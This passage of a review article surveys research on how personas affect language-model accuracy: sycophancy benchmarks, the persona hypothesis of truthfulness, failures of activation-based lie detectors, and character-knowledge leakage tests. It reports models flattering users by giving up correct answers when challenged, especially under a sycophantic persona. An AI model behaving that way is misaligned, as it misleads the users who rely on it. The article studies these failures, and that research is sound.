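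Asking for warmth in a system prompt had a smaller and less consistent effect than training for it, although Qwen still lost up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in longer conversations. Telling them to put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic, but they also more often failed to reassure or agree with users who deserved it. Across both prompts, 94 percent of the sycophantic failures came after the first reply, so a single-question test would miss most of them.

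### Truthful and untruthful speakers

A friendly tone could affect factual answers if a model associates truthfulness with particular kinds of speaker. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose that models do this. Scientific agencies and reputable newspapers tend to share a style and a respect for facts, while conspiracy sites share other habits. A model that learns to predict text from both groups could learn to tell them apart. It would then infer from a question which kind of speaker is likely to answer, and reply accordingly.

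With only two kinds of speaker, truthful ($T$) and untruthful ($U$), the probability of a true answer to question $x$ is

$$p(\text{true} \mid x) = p(T \mid x)\,p(\text{true} \mid T, x) + p(U \mid x)\,p(\text{true} \mid U, x)$$

Suppose truthful speakers are correct 90 percent of the time and untruthful ones 10 percent. If the model assigns a probability of 0.36 to the speaker being truthful, it answers correctly 39 percent of the time ($0.36 \times 0.9 + 0.64 \times 0.1$). Raising that probability to 0.80 increases the figure to 74 percent, although the model hasn't learned any new facts.

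Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on true answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The share of truthful answers rose from 39.0 to 74.4 percent on other questions from the set, which involved unrelated facts. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 9.8 percent. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia questions didn't help, so practice at answering questions can't explain the gain.

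The researchers could also use the model's internal activity before it began its answer to predict whether that answer would be truthful. The predictions were better than chance but far from reliable. Their F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was about 65 percent.

In a third experiment, Joshi and colleagues tested where this ability comes from by training small networks on equations from four invented speakers. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, so the same symbol applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 in a true equation and 1 in a false one. When two speakers were reliable on every operator and the other two on none, the researchers could predict from a network's activity whether its next answer would be true, even for operators they hadn't used to build the predictor. Prediction was harder when each speaker was reliable on different operators. The ability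 therefore seems to depend on training data that includes a group of consistently truthful speakers.

The evidence from real language is less conclusive. Many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, and "no" is often the right answer, so the model may partly have learned to say no. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54.2 to 59.4 percent, which is within the margin of error. Untruthful training had a much clearer effect, lowering the score to 30.7 percent.

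Later work complicates the idea that a model keeps one internal record of what is true. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports a finding by Lampinen and colleagues that the direction in a model's activity that separates true claims from false ones depends on the persona the model is playing. When the model plays a conspiracy theorist, that direction may mark the conspiracy theory as true. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight methods for reading truthfulness from a model's activity, and many failed when the persona's beliefs contradicted reality. Many of the methods also tracked other things, such as whether a reply followed instructions or was likely. The 65 percent result might have a similar explanation.

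If the hypothesis is right, it may also explain why expert personas improve exam scores so little. A persona can help a model choose between a fact and a misconception that it has seen in training, but it can't supply a fact that the model never learned. Today's assistants are also trained to be truthful, which may leave little for an expert persona to improve.

### When a character knows too much

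A correct answer can still be what researchers call a character hallucination if it shows knowledge the character could not have, as when an agent playing a knight explains vaccines. The idea goes back at least to *Character-LLM* (Shao and colleagues, 2023), which trained agents to play particular people. *CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested how well newer models stay within the limits of a character's knowledge, using 40 real and fictional characters from five cultural regions.

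Each test has two parts, which the model answers in separate conversations. The first is a question about whether the character knows something from a later period or another fictional world, and the right answer is no. The second is a factual question about the same thing, with four possible answers and the option of declining. A knight who says he has never heard of vaccines but then picks the correct description of them passes the first part and fails the second.

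| Model | Correctly denies knowing it | Correctly declines the question | Denies knowing it but answers anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 18.9% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 45.2% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0% | 64.4% | 33.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 37.5% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.6% | 59.5% | 24.7% |

Most of these models recognise the limits of a character's knowledge far more often than they keep to them. In 519 cases, GPT-5.5 denied that its character knew a person and then correctly answered a question about that person. In 510 of those cases, it also gave the right facts when playing that person, so lucky guesses don't explain the correct answers. The format probably makes these failures more common, because four of the five options are answers, whereas a character in an ordinary conversation could simply express confusion.

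In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) let characters reply freely. In one scene, a character who speaks no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse. A companion asks what they said, and the character mentions the mirror. To account for guessing, Zhang wrote a second version of every scene with a different hidden fact. If 80 percent of replies name the fact from their own scene and 10 percent name the fact from the other version, the score is the difference, 70 points.

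Eleven open-weight models with up to 40 billion parameters averaged 66.7 points for speech that the character couldn't understand and 72.2 for speech it couldn't hear, where lower is better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 scored at most 1.0, which shows that a model can stay within what its character hears and understands. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 26.0 for the unknown language, but only 3.0 when it reasoned for longer. Small changes in the prompt could also make a model much worse. Gemma 4 31B went from 0 to 62 points on unheard speech when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene information.

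Leaving the secret out of the input was the most reliable remedy. When the model received only what its character could observe, the average score across four kinds of secret fell from 60.7 points to zero, and characters still used the information they were allowed to have. A game developer can hide an overheard conversation this way, but not the knight's knowledge of vaccines, which is stored in the model's parameters.

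### Which personas move accuracy

Personas have the largest measured effects on factual accuracy when they specify how to treat a user who disagrees. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) prompted a model to adopt different personas and challenged its answers to TruthfulQA questions over several turns. After the last turn, 59.6 percent of the model's answers were correct without a special persona, 81.9 percent with an objective persona and 8.7 percent with a strongly sycophantic one. With the sycophantic persona, the model had changed its answer to 86 percent of the questions by the second turn.

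| Persona | Measured change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Occupation or relationship, exam questions | No significant gain over no persona |
| Expert description, small models, exam questions | Losses of 1.4 to 22.1 points |
| Expert role, open-ended requests | Unclear, because judges disagree |
| Warm manner, through training | Loss of about 7 points, or 11 when the user states a false belief |
| Objective manner, under challenge | Gain of 22.3 points |
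| Strongly sycophantic manner, under challenge | Loss of 50.9 points |

The figures come from different models and questions, so their exact sizes aren't comparable. The gain for the objective persona was measured in a test where users keep pressing for a wrong answer, and it would probably be much smaller on an ordinary exam.

There is less evidence about the biographical details that fill most personas. *Principled Personas* found that irrelevant attributes, such as a name or a favourite colour, often lowered performance, even in the largest models. None of these experiments tested a model's knowledge after giving it a complete everyday profile, like that of the skier who hates Mexican food.
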